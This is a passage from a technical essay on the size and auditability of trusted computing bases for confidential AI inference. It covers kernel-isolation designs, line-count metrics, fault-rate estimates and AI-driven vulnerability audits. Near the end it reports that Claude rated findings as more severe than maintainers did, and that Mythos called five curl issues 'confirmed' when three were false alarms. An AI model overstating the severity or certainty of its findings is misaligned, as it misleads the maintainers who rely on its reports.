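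Small kernels are less compatible with existing software. Ahmad and colleagues observe that microkernels and formally verified kernels typically require extensive redesign of the system, and that users choose ordinary kernels for convenience. This is a problem for the biopsy service because its serving engine and GPU driver are both written for Linux. One compromise is a library operating system, which imitates enough of Linux to run ordinary programs. Zhang and colleagues count 57,000 lines in the kernel of one such system, Gramine-TDX. But giving each customer a separate kernel means giving each a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the model, and Zhang and colleagues' test server could run only 64 confidential virtual machines at once.

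Veil keeps Linux but removes some of its privileges. AMD's processors provide four privilege levels within a confidential virtual machine, and software at a higher level decides which memory the lower levels can read. Veil runs a small security monitor at the highest level and the Linux kernel at a lower one, so the monitor can block the kernel from reading a program's memory. Because a virtual processor's level is fixed for as long as it exists, Veil makes a copy of each virtual processor for every level it needs and switches between the copies.

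The monitor and its services have about 4,100 lines of code. Linux has 31 million, although that count includes a lot of code for hardware the machine does not have. Ahmad and colleagues had to change fewer than 1,200 lines in Linux and the host's hypervisor. Ordinary programs ran at their usual speed, while programs that used one of Veil's protected services ran 2 to 64 per cent slower.

Veil removes the kernel from the user's TCB but not the program it protects. Zhang and colleagues point out that Veil stops the kernel from reading the program's data but doesn't stop the program from handing the data over through an ordinary request. A serving engine protected by Veil would therefore remain in the TCB. Veil also requires changes to the hypervisor, which is a practical obstacle because the cloud company has to agree to make them.

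Erebor restricts both the kernel and the service program, and the cloud company does not have to change anything. The version that Zhang and colleagues built runs on Intel's TDX. Its monitor has the same hardware privilege as the guest kernel, so it has to keep the kernel from executing any instruction that could undo the protection, such as one that changes which memory a program can reach. The developers first replace these instructions in the kernel's source code with calls to the monitor. When the virtual machine starts, the monitor loads before the kernel and scans the kernel's binary for any byte sequence that forms a forbidden instruction. If it finds one, it does not start the kernel. Once the kernel is running, it can neither alter its own code nor run data as code, so it cannot bring the instructions back. The customer's attestation needs to cover only the firmware and the monitor.

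Each customer's data goes into a separate sandbox. The service program loads its files, reserves its memory and starts its threads before the data arrives. The monitor then receives the question over an encrypted channel and places it in the sandbox. After that, the monitor shuts the sandbox down if the program makes any system call other than to exchange data with the customer through the monitor. The monitor pads the answer to a fixed length before sending it, because length can carry information. It clears the memory when the session ends. All the sandboxes can share one read-only copy of the model. With a 4-gigabyte model, eight sandboxes needed about 8 gigabytes of memory, where separate copies would have taken about 36.

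Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has under 5,000 lines of code. They tested it with five programs. The slowest result was for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which ran 13.2 per cent slower than in a normal confidential virtual machine and took 53 per cent longer to start. These slowdowns are modest given that the design removes both the kernel and the inference code from the user's TCB.

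However, the biopsy service could not adopt Erebor as it stands. The design excludes GPUs and other accelerators. The prototype also switched off loadable kernel modules, which Linux normally uses to load NVIDIA's driver, and used a simulated channel in place of the network connection to the customer. Giving every customer a separate sandbox stops data leaking through other customers' answers, but it also prevents the engine from grouping questions. On a GPU, the resulting overhead could be far more than 13 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure it.

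### Choosing a simpler protocol

A service can also shrink its TCB by doing the same job with less code. Web traffic normally uses the TLS encryption protocol, and Google's TLS library, BoringSSL, has about 1.2 million lines. For its confidential services, Google puts a second encrypted channel inside the TLS connection. The TLS layer can then end at the load balancer without exposing the data, which the inner channel keeps encrypted. Google built the inner channel with Noise, a simpler framework for encrypted channels, in about 2,500 lines.

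The Noise code thus replaces the TLS library in the user's TCB. Google made both counts itself, and the comparison somewhat favors Noise because BoringSSL is a general cryptographic library that does much more than run one channel. The main drawback is that a user of the inner channel needs additional client software, whereas every web browser already has TLS.

How much this helps depends on what else is in the TCB. If an ordinary Linux kernel remains, removing 1.2 million lines cuts the total of more than 32 million by less than 4 per cent. With a minimal kernel, the TLS library could easily be the largest component. In either case, removing it probably matters more than its share of the lines suggests, because protocol code is among the first to process messages from strangers.

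### Whether added layers enlarge the TCB again

Monitors and sandboxes are also software that somebody has to check. In *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation*, Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) criticize current designs for piling up such layers. Their example combines a confidential virtual machine that keeps out the hypervisor, a monitor inside it that protects the user's keys from the guest kernel, and gVisor around a language model's runtime to stop the runtime from leaking prompts. Each mechanism deals with one kind of attack and adds its own trusted code. No single attestation shows the customer how the layers fit together, and moving a service to another cloud may require replacing several of them.

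The objection is correct for some layers but not others. A relay that carries only ciphertext adds nothing to the user's TCB. Veil's monitor does add to it, because the monitor controls all the memory in the virtual machine and a bug in it could expose the biopsy question even if Linux had no flaws. But adding 4,100 lines is worthwhile because the user no longer has to trust the kernel. The benefit of gVisor is less clear. It removes the serving engine from the TCB but adds itself, and the guest kernel stays. If the engine was neither malicious nor buggy, the user has only gained another program to worry about.

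Ghosn and colleagues propose replacing the stack with one monitor, Tyche, that runs beneath all other software and manages every boundary. A program that owns a region of memory can share part of it with another program, or carve part of it off and lose access to that part. Tyche counts a region as exclusive only if it was carved off at every step in its history. Its attestations list which regions are exclusive and which are shared, so a remote party can check the whole arrangement.

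In the Tyche demonstration, the cloud company's Linux system splits off a virtual machine for the user, which then splits off an inner region for the language model's runtime. The runtime can communicate only with the user's virtual machine, so it cannot send prompts to the model's owner. The user's virtual machine cannot read the inner region, so the user cannot see the weights. The cloud company cannot read the virtual machine or the inner region. It can still take its memory back, but Tyche wipes the memory first. This setup ran about 2 per cent slower than Linux without these protections.

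Tyche has about 10,000 lines of code, with 4,000 for the rules about who owns what and 6,000 for applying them on Intel's processors. Because one monitor enforces every boundary, a single serious bug could open them all at once, whereas an attacker who breaks out of gVisor still has to get out of the confidential virtual machine.

The larger concession is that Tyche's threat model excludes attackers who read the memory chips or the connections between devices, because Tyche runs without special confidential-computing hardware and does not encrypt memory. An operator who can open the case could copy the biopsy question out of memory. Ghosn and colleagues note that encrypting memory and device connections in hardware could prevent this, but it would also add hardware mechanisms and firmware to the TCB, which already includes the hardware, including physical devices.

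## How the size of a trusted computing base is measured

P2 is the claim that the list of trusted parts is small, by a measure that tracks how difficult the parts are to check. The usual measure is source lines of code (SLOC), the number of lines in a program's text, excluding blank lines and comments. A tool such as cloc counts them after identifying each file's programming language. The count is easy to obtain, and it makes some sense as a measure because any line can contain a mistake. But it also depends on habits that have nothing to do with security, such as whether a programmer writes an instruction on one line or spreads it over four.

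For a program as large as Linux, the line count depends on the counting tool. OSTechNix, a Linux website, ran four tools on the same copy of Linux 7.2. One gave a total of 43.18 million lines, two gave about 42.58 million, and cloc, with its default settings, gave about 2.17 million fewer than those two. Tools can also misidentify the language of a file. A reader of LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, asked whether the kernel really contained code in the language Clojure, as one count had listed. An editor replied that it did not, and that cloc seemed to have misidentified some configuration files.

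News reports about the size of Linux are hard to reconcile for similar reasons. The source tree passed 40 million lines in early 2025, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. But in *The Linux Kernel Tree About To Hit 40 Million Lines*, Teo (2026) forwarded an article from the news site Phoronix that still described this milestone as upcoming in April 2026. Ten weeks later, Phoronix had counted more than 43 million lines, according to *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (Linux Pro Magazine, 2026). Linux grows by about 400,000 lines per release, so most of the apparent jump must come from a change in how people counted.

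### What a count leaves out

Choosing what to include can change a count a hundredfold, while the choice of tool changes the count for Linux by a few per cent. *MicroHasTEE* (Krook, 2026) describes a system for programming small ARM chips that have a Secure World and a Normal World, like the one on the board Kiri and colleagues used to test VECODI. A developer writes the software for both worlds as one Haskell program. The compiler can then reject the program if its two halves assign control of a device differently. Krook tested the system on a door lock, where the Secure World stores the PIN and controls the bolt.

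His figures support several different answers to the question of how large the trusted part is:

- The framework that coordinates the two worlds has about 400 lines.
- All the Haskell and C code specific to MicroHasTEE comes to 2,408 lines, 2,068 of them Haskell and 340 C.
- Device drivers, startup code and linker scripts bring the total to 4,548.
- The Haskell compiler, its runtime system and its standard library bring it to 36,587, the figure that Krook reports for the TCB.

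Even the last figure omits the C compiler, the C library, the linker and the assembler. Krook acknowledges that the system depends on them but leaves them out to keep the presentation simple. The test for P1 would count the C compiler, because an attacker who controlled it could produce a lock that also opens to a second PIN. The compiler is a version of GCC, which Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts at hundreds of thousands of lines, so including it would multiply Krook's total several times.

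The line count omits the C library, which takes up 72.3 of the 232.7 kibibytes in the Secure World's program, or 31 per cent. It also overstates how much of the Haskell library the program contains. Krook counts 13,258 lines for that library because he includes every module that MicroHasTEE loads, even if MicroHasTEE uses only one definition from it. The compiler later removes the unused definitions.

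In *CCX*, Schulze, Holz and Freiling (2026) count only the code they added. They wanted to run programs written for Intel's SGX on ARM processors without changing the source code. ARM processors have no SGX instructions, so CCX imitates them in the monitor, the firmware with the highest privilege on the chip. This added 4,462 lines of code to a monitor of about 593,000 lines, an increase of 0.75 per cent.

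Schulze and colleagues compare CCX's line count with those of three other systems that imitate SGX, which have 5,500, 9,090 and 13,719 lines. CCX's count is the smallest, but it covers only code added to a much larger monitor, whereas the largest count, HyperEnclave's, covers a complete small hypervisor. If the whole monitor is included, CCX has about 597,000 trusted lines, more than 40 times HyperEnclave's count. Schulze and colleagues concede that counting the full TCB changes the results. They point out that the other two systems also depend on code outside their counts, including a Linux kernel in one case, and that HyperEnclave lacks the protection of a hardware TEE.

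The figure of 593,000 may be too high, because firmware of this kind supports many boards and any one board runs only part of it. The count of 4,462 lines, on the other hand, excludes about 6,000 lines that the team changed in Intel's SGX development kit. Some of that kit runs inside the protected program, where a bug could expose the program's secrets.

The increment is the right figure for someone who already depends on the monitor and is deciding whether to install CCX. The person with the biopsy question needs the total, because a vendor could truthfully say that a new security layer adds less than 1 per cent to the TCB even if the rest is far too large to check.

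### Code that an attacker can reach

Counting every line in a source tree overstates the size of the trusted computing base, because most of the code never runs on a given machine. According to Leemhuis, drivers make up more than half of Linux. AMD's driver alone has more than six million lines, according to a Phoronix headline, and a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs has little use for it.

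In *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (2013), Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues present a tool that leaves unneeded code out of the Linux kernel. Linux had more than 11,000 configuration options at the time. Distributors such as Ubuntu switch on as many as possible because they cannot know what their users will need. The tool records which kernel functions run while a server does its normal work, then identifies the options those functions require. It compiles a new kernel with those options and a few that the recording cannot detect. For a web server, about ten minutes of recording was enough. The new kernel handled requests at about the same speed as Ubuntu's, and a security scanner that sent unusual requests found no significant difference between them.

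To compare the kernels, Kurmus and colleagues counted only the code that a particular attacker could reach. They began with a map of which functions call which others. The attacker can call some functions directly, and these are the entry functions. Others are barriers, such as a function that checks for administrator rights. The measured size is then:

Σ SLOC(f), over every function f that can be reached from an entry function without passing a barrier

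They calculated this sum for two attackers. The first can use every entry point, including the hardware, and meets no barriers, so the sum covers the entire compiled kernel and every module it might load. It came to 6.08 million lines for Ubuntu's kernel and 0.90 million for the version tailored to the web server. The second attacker controls only an unprivileged program and can reach 2.40 million lines of Ubuntu's kernel or 0.43 million of the tailored one. The measured size of the same Linux release can therefore differ by a factor of 14, depending on its configuration and the attacker. Kurmus and colleagues recommend stating the configuration whenever a size for Linux is quoted.

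Neither attacker quite matches the threat to the biopsy service. A malicious serving engine would be in much the same position as the unprivileged program. But a hostile host provides the virtual machine's disk and network devices, so it can also send bad data directly to the guest kernel's drivers. A count for the service would have to include those drivers as well as the entry functions.

Which code is reachable also depends on whether the barriers work. If a permission check has a bug, the code behind it becomes reachable. An attacker who uses one flaw to corrupt the kernel's memory may then be able to run code that no entry function leads to. Removing code from the kernel is therefore safer than leaving it in and showing that nobody should be able to reach it.

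### The biopsy server in lines of code

Some parts of the biopsy server have published line counts, and the two smallest kernels below could replace its Linux guest. One is seL4, a microkernel, which means it does only the work that needs full control of the processor and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

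| Part | Lines | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.2, whole source tree | 40.4 to 43.2 million | OSTechNix, 2026; total lines, range across four tools |
| Linux as compiled for Ubuntu 12.04 | 6.08 million | Kurmus and colleagues; SLOC, including loadable modules |
| The same kernel, tailored to a web server | 0.90 million | Kurmus and colleagues; SLOC |
| Gramine-TDX, a minimal guest kernel | 57,000 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 |
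| seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 | Heiser, 2026; SLOC, kernel only |
| NVIDIA's GPU kernel driver | no figure | Source code is public |
| PyTorch, a machine-learning library | no figure | Source code is public |
| vLLM, a serving engine | no figure | Source code is public |
| Intel's TDX module | no figure | Source code is public |
| GPU firmware | unknown | Source code is closed |
| Processor microcode | unknown | Source code is closed |

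Anyone can count the code in the four public components that have no figure, but a useful count has to specify the release, the build options and the included libraries. These components are unlikely to be negligible. Even on Kiri and colleagues' microcontroller, the code for running a very small model came to nearly 35,000 lines, most of it from a neural-network library. Nobody outside the manufacturers can count the closed components, so any total for the server is a lower bound. Counting the closed components as zero would make a service look smaller the more of its code the manufacturer kept secret.

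The small kernels also do less than Linux. seL4 has no file system, networking or drivers of its own, so a service built on it needs other code for these jobs, and some of that code would handle the biopsy question. The tailored Linux kernel is a more realistic guide to what the service could run today. But it dates from about 2012, and Linux's source tree has more than doubled since 2015, so a similar kernel would probably be larger now. For the user's policy, the trusted software on an ordinary Linux guest is therefore probably at least a million lines, which makes P2 hard to defend.

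### Measures other than lines

A trusted computing base can also be measured by the size of the compiled program in bytes. This includes libraries that a line count may overlook, so it would have included the C library missing from Krook's count. Kurmus and colleagues' tailoring cut Ubuntu's kernel and modules from 72.9 to 6.4 megabytes, a somewhat larger reduction than the one in lines. But the size in bytes excludes the tools that build the program, such as the Haskell compiler, which accounts for 10,137 of Krook's trusted lines. It also changes with the compiler's settings, even when the source code stays the same.

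A program's **dependency closure** is everything it uses, everything those parts use in turn, and so on. This measure is well suited to the inference stack, where a serving engine relies on machine-learning libraries that rely on further libraries. It shows an auditor which outside projects the service has to trust. But the closure includes a whole module even when the program needs only one function from it, as with Krook's Haskell library. It can also miss anything the program loads at runtime without declaring it in advance.

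A system's **attack surface** is the set of places where an attacker can interact with it. Michael Howard and colleagues introduced the idea, and Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later formalised it, according to *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015). Manadhata and Wing look at the methods an attacker can call, the channels they can connect to, such as network sockets, and the data they can send or receive. Two programs of the same length can have very different attack surfaces if one accepts only a number from a single source and the other processes documents from anyone on the internet.

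The number of entry points is a poor guide to the complexity behind each one. MicroHasTEE lets the Normal World enter the Secure World at only one point, but the Normal World sends a block of bytes through it that contains a function's number and its arguments. Secure code has to unpack the block, look up the function and run it. A developer can therefore make any number of functions available without adding an entry point. The unpacking code also has to handle whatever an attacker sends, which makes it a likely place for a serious mistake.

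An auditor also needs to know how quickly the code changes. Linux gains roughly 400,000 lines every two months (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines*, 2025), or more than 6,500 a day. This figure understates the work because rewriting an old line does not add to the total. Small kernels can be far more stable, and an audit of a stable kernel stays useful for longer. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) report in *The Jury Is In* that the L4 family of microkernels, which includes seL4, grew from 6,000 to 9,000 lines in 20 years. Stability does not prove quality, though, because a flaw can remain in unchanged code for decades.

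For a mathematical proof, the size that matters is the length of the specification, the written statement of what the code should do. Heiser reports that the effort of proving code correct grows with the square of this length, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. Dividing a specification of size n into k equal and independent modules would reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k. He calls this estimate highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the original. Dividing the specification also helps little with seL4, because its functions depend heavily on one another.

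These measures can give different results for the same change. When Google replaced its TLS library with 2,500 lines of Noise code, the trusted code for that job shrank by more than 99 per cent, leaving an auditor far less to read. The number of channels stayed the same, because the service still had one encrypted channel open to strangers.

### Whether smaller means fewer flaws

The simplest argument for a small TCB is that longer programs contain more mistakes. Biggs and colleagues cite two estimates of the fault rate. Les Hatton's, from 1997, is an average of six faults per 1,000 lines, and between 0.5 and 1 at best. A later estimate by Parastoo Mohagheghi and colleagues is between 1 and 3. At the most optimistic rate of 0.5, Biggs and colleagues expect about 13,000 bugs in Linux, which had 26 million lines when they wrote. But that count covers the whole source tree, and at the same rate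 the kernel that Ubuntu compiled would have about 3,000 bugs and the tailored one about 450.

The same estimates give a rough idea of how small a TCB would have to be to contain no bugs. If bugs occur independently at an average rate of d per line, the chance that n lines contain none is e^(−dn). At 0.5 bugs per 1,000 lines, VECODI's 1,523-line guard program would have a 47 per cent chance of being free of bugs, and a 10,000-line kernel would have less than a 1 per cent chance.

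Most bugs don't break the security policy, however. If one in ten did, the 10,000-line kernel would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no relevant flaw, compared with about 6 per cent for a kernel of 57,000 lines and practically zero for 900,000 lines. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, and the bug rates are old and come from other kinds of software. The calculation also describes code before a special security check, which should improve the odds. It still suggests that there is no particular size at which software becomes safe, because each additional line makes a flawless TCB a little less likely.

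The assumption that flaws are spread evenly is also doubtful. Kurmus and colleagues' tailored web-server kernel had 85 per cent fewer lines than Ubuntu's, but only 60 per cent fewer of the functions in which people had found security flaws over the previous seven years. By their figures, the code they kept had one such function for every 2,650 lines, compared with one for every 10,200 in the code they removed.

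They suspect this happens because people examine heavily used code more closely and so find more of its flaws. If they are right, the removed code had more undiscovered flaws than the records suggest. One known flaw in RDS, a rarely used type of network connection, let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The tailored kernels did not contain the RDS code.

Vulnerabilities are similarly concentrated in Windows. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* used records of which functions were running to identify the exposed parts of Windows 8. These parts made up 48.4 per cent of the program files and contained 94.6 per cent of the known vulnerabilities. The finding has the same weakness, because people may have looked harder at the parts they used.

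The study also tested statistical models for predicting which files are vulnerable. Applied to all of Windows 8, the models identified only 7 per cent of the vulnerable program files. When restricted to the exposed parts, they identified 10 per cent, and half of the files they flagged were false alarms. An auditor who relied on such predictions to decide what to read would miss most of the vulnerable files. This matters for P2 because measuring code is much easier than locating its dangerous mistakes.

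Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of a small TCB more directly. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database had rated critical by late 2017, and asked what each would have done in an operating system with the same features built on seL4. No such system existed, so they imagined one, along with a bug-free application that needed networking, storage and a display. Two of them judged each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little documentation to classify.

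| Effect of the flaw on the imagined system | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None, because a microkernel would isolate the faulty code | 33 | 29% |
| None, but only if the microkernel had been proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Could only stop a service the application uses | 19 | 17% |
| Could still affect the secrecy or integrity of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| Unchanged | 5 | 4% |

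One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless devices. In Linux, an attacker could exploit it with a malicious network packet to overwrite the kernel's memory. On a microkernel, the driver would be a separate program with no access to that memory or to the application. One of the five unchanged flaws was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which could rewrite the firmware that starts the phone, so an attacker could take control before the kernel was running.

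Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical. For a sealed workload, the number that could still break its policy matters more. If the policy covers only secrecy, the 19 flaws that merely stop a service do not matter. By the team's individual scores, 16 of the 43 flaws in the next group threaten secrecy. With the five unchanged flaws, 21 of the 112, or 19 per cent, could still expose data.

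The method has several limits. The judgements favour a design that one of the three helped create, and the imagined application makes the best possible use of the microkernel's protection, for example by encrypting its files before passing them to the file system. The team admits that most existing programs would not do this. It also estimates a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. The largest gap is that the team counts the Linux flaws the new system would avoid but not the flaws it would introduce. Whoever wrote its drivers and file systems would make mistakes too. Heiser himself notes that critical flaws have turned up in commercial microkernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY.

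Rewritten software can be much smaller than the original. Heiser describes an Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, that has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver. The code is shorter partly because LionsOS fixes each system's structure in advance, which suits a machine with a single job.

The study is better evidence for separating code than for shortening it, because most of the benefit comes from moving faulty code to where it can do less damage. This would work even if the whole system had as many lines as Linux. The biopsy service would gain less from separation than the imagined application. On a microkernel, a flaw in the GPU driver would no longer give an attacker control of the whole virtual machine, but it could still expose the biopsy question, because the driver handles the question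 before encrypting it for the GPU.

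## How much an audit by reading and testing can find

The number of lines in a trusted computing base shows how much there is to check, but not whether an auditor will find its flaws. P3 is the claim that people can check something small until no relevant flaw remains. Most audits consist of reading the code and testing it, and AI systems do a growing share of both. The alternative is a machine-checked proof, which only a few programs have.

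### Four meanings of "complete"

When a company announces a complete audit, it could mean that someone read every line, that tests ran every path through the program, that the audit covered every possible input, or that the audit found every relevant flaw. P3 requires the last, and none of the other three guarantees it.

Someone who reads every line can still miss a flaw that no single line contains, such as a forgotten permission check. Code can also be harmless until something around it changes. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found a flaw of this kind in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a mistake from 2003 that became a security flaw only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. A reader could have passed the original code as safe and then passed the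 2010 changes too.

A path is one route through a program's branches. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions produce 2³⁰ paths, about a billion, and a loop that can repeat any number of times makes the number unlimited. Even running every path would not be enough, because many inputs can follow the same path. For example, a routine that divides a total by a count has a single path and fails only when the count is zero. Researchers had tested the FFmpeg library for years by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes, but they missed its flaw because only a very abnormal video would have triggered it.

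Testing every input would have caught it, but that is infeasible even for a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers, and the tester would still have to recognise a wrong result. Crashes and memory errors are easy to recognise. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects them automatically. No comparable tool detects that a serving engine has sent the biopsy question to another customer, because the program keeps running and the reply is ordinary text. A leak through the timing of the reply does not appear in the output.

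Even after reading every line and running every test, an auditor can't tell whether all the flaws have been found, so they have to estimate how many remain.

### What one reading costs

Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), analysed records from a training course for programmers. They found that reviewing up to 200 lines an hour was effective, and that reviewers working at that rate caught a little more than half of the mistakes in the code. The table uses a slightly more careful rate of 150 lines an hour, with one reader.

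| Code | Lines | Hours for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| VECODI's guard program | about 1,500 | 10 |
| A kernel the size of seL4 | 10,000 | 67 |
| The ARM monitor that CCX extends | 593,000 | 3,950 |
| Linux tailored to a web server | 900,000 | 6,000 |
| The Linux source tree, by Ahmad and colleagues' count | 31 million | 207,000 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, reading the ARM monitor once takes about two person-years, and reading the whole Linux tree once takes about a hundred. Linux gains roughly 2.4 million lines a year, so eight people would have to read full time to keep up with the additions.

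If each reader catches half of the remaining mistakes, seven readings would leave less than 1 per cent of the original mistakes. For the 10,000-line kernel, seven readings would take about 470 hours of work, which a company could easily pay for. For the ARM monitor, they would take about 14 person-years, and by then the developers would have changed much of the code.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats the readers' chances of finding a mistake as independent. The mistakes that the first six readers missed are likely to be subtle, and the seventh will probably miss most of them too.

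### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Auditors can use the same method, called capture and recapture, on flaws. Two reviewers work separately and then compare their lists. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is:

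N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, a second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If she also found half of all the flaws, her 10 imply a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain undiscovered.

Such small numbers make the estimate unreliable. One more flaw in common would reduce it to 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24. A larger problem is that the method assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. If the program contained 20 ordinary flaws and another 20 that neither reviewer could find, the reviewers would produce the same lists, and the estimate would still be 20 when the true number was 40.

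The same bias appears in milder cases, where some flaws are merely harder for everyone. Let p be the first reviewer's chance of finding a given flaw and q the second reviewer's. The estimate then comes out at roughly

N × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + cov(p, q))

where p̄ and q̄ are the averages over all flaws. The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive when the flaws that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other, and this pushes the estimate below the true number. Two reviewers with the same training, or two copies of the same AI model, will tend to have a high covariance. The method therefore gives something closer to a minimum than to a total.

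Another approach is to plant flaws in the code and see how many the auditors find. The US defence research agency DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final searched 54 million lines of real software containing 63 planted flaws. Together they found 54 of these, or 86 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier.

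The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the software would have contained 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 of them, which is hard to believe for 54 million lines. The lowest fault rate that Biggs and colleagues cite, 0.5 per 1,000 lines, would mean 27,000 bugs, of which 270 would be security flaws even if only one in a hundred affected security. The planted flaws were probably much easier to find than the average real one, so 86 per cent likely overstates how thorough the search was.

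### Whether flaws run out

If people keep finding and fixing flaws in the same code, reports should eventually become rare. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62 per cent were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent, which suggests that fewer were left to find. But the decline was slow, and the old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

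Twenty years later, Mythos found another flaw in OpenBSD that lets an outsider crash the machine. It dated from 1998, so it was present for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. If half of the remaining flaws had been found every 2.6 years, only about one in 1,300 would have lasted 27 years. The true half-life may be longer, since 2.6 years is a minimum. But this flaw's survival also fits the pattern behind the bias in capture and recapture, in which people gradually find the flaws they are able to see and the hard ones remain.

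In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average. In a given year, other people found and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile. So little overlap suggests that the software contained many flaws. The overlap may also be small because people who stockpile exploits have good reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find.

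Daniel Stenberg proposes a more direct test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). He leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data over networks that runs on billions of devices. If tools had found nearly all the old vulnerabilities, he reasons, new reports should mostly concern recent code, and the average age of newly found vulnerabilities should fall towards zero. In curl's records up to April 2026, neither that average nor the number of bugs fixed had begun to fall. Stenberg acknowledges that one project is weak evidence, but few projects record the age of their vulnerabilities so carefully.

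### AI systems as auditors

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and prompt Mythos to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code for possible flaws and runs the program to test whether they are real. To spread the search, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw, and then separate copies each start from a different file. Another copy reviews the reports and discards trivial ones.

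The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. The team also reports a memory error in an unnamed hypervisor, the kind of program an operator relies on to contain a workload.

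DARPA's competition was cheaper per line. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost of the final at $359,000 for computing and language models, or less than one cent per line. A person covering 150 lines an hour would need about 180 years of full-time work to read the same code once.

Outsiders can check only some of Anthropic's claims. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, so the team withheld the details of the rest. For some of these, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports so that readers can later confirm the reports existed at the time.

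Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent to be high or critical.

The software's maintainers rated fewer findings as severe than Claude did. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports that among findings both sides had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two levels of severity and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. He counts 245 findings in the ledger that Anthropic had withdrawn and 202 that maintainers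 had fixed, though Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release.

### The case of curl

The best public record of repeated audits is curl's, because its maintainers publish their verdicts on the reports they receive. The program has 176,000 non-blank lines of C, about a fifth the size of the tailored Linux kernel. By late April 2026, after 29 years of development, the project had published 188 vulnerabilities. It had also gone through years of fuzzing and several paid audits, and AI tools had recently prompted another two or three hundred bug fixes.

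Further searches followed:

| Search in 2026 | Reports | The maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits engineer, one week, June | 22 issues | 1 vulnerability confirmed by 12 June |
| Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security, August | nothing new | |
| AISLE, a few days later | 29 findings | 28 valid, 24 of them vulnerabilities, fixed over the next two releases |
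| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 wrong |

Stenberg describes the first of these searches in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The report he received listed what the search had covered, including every file parser, every login method and the build system. The search covered nearly all of curl and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not clearly better than earlier tools, though he considers all modern AI tools far better than older code analysers. The Trail of Bits figure comes from his newsletter of 12 June and may have risen since then.

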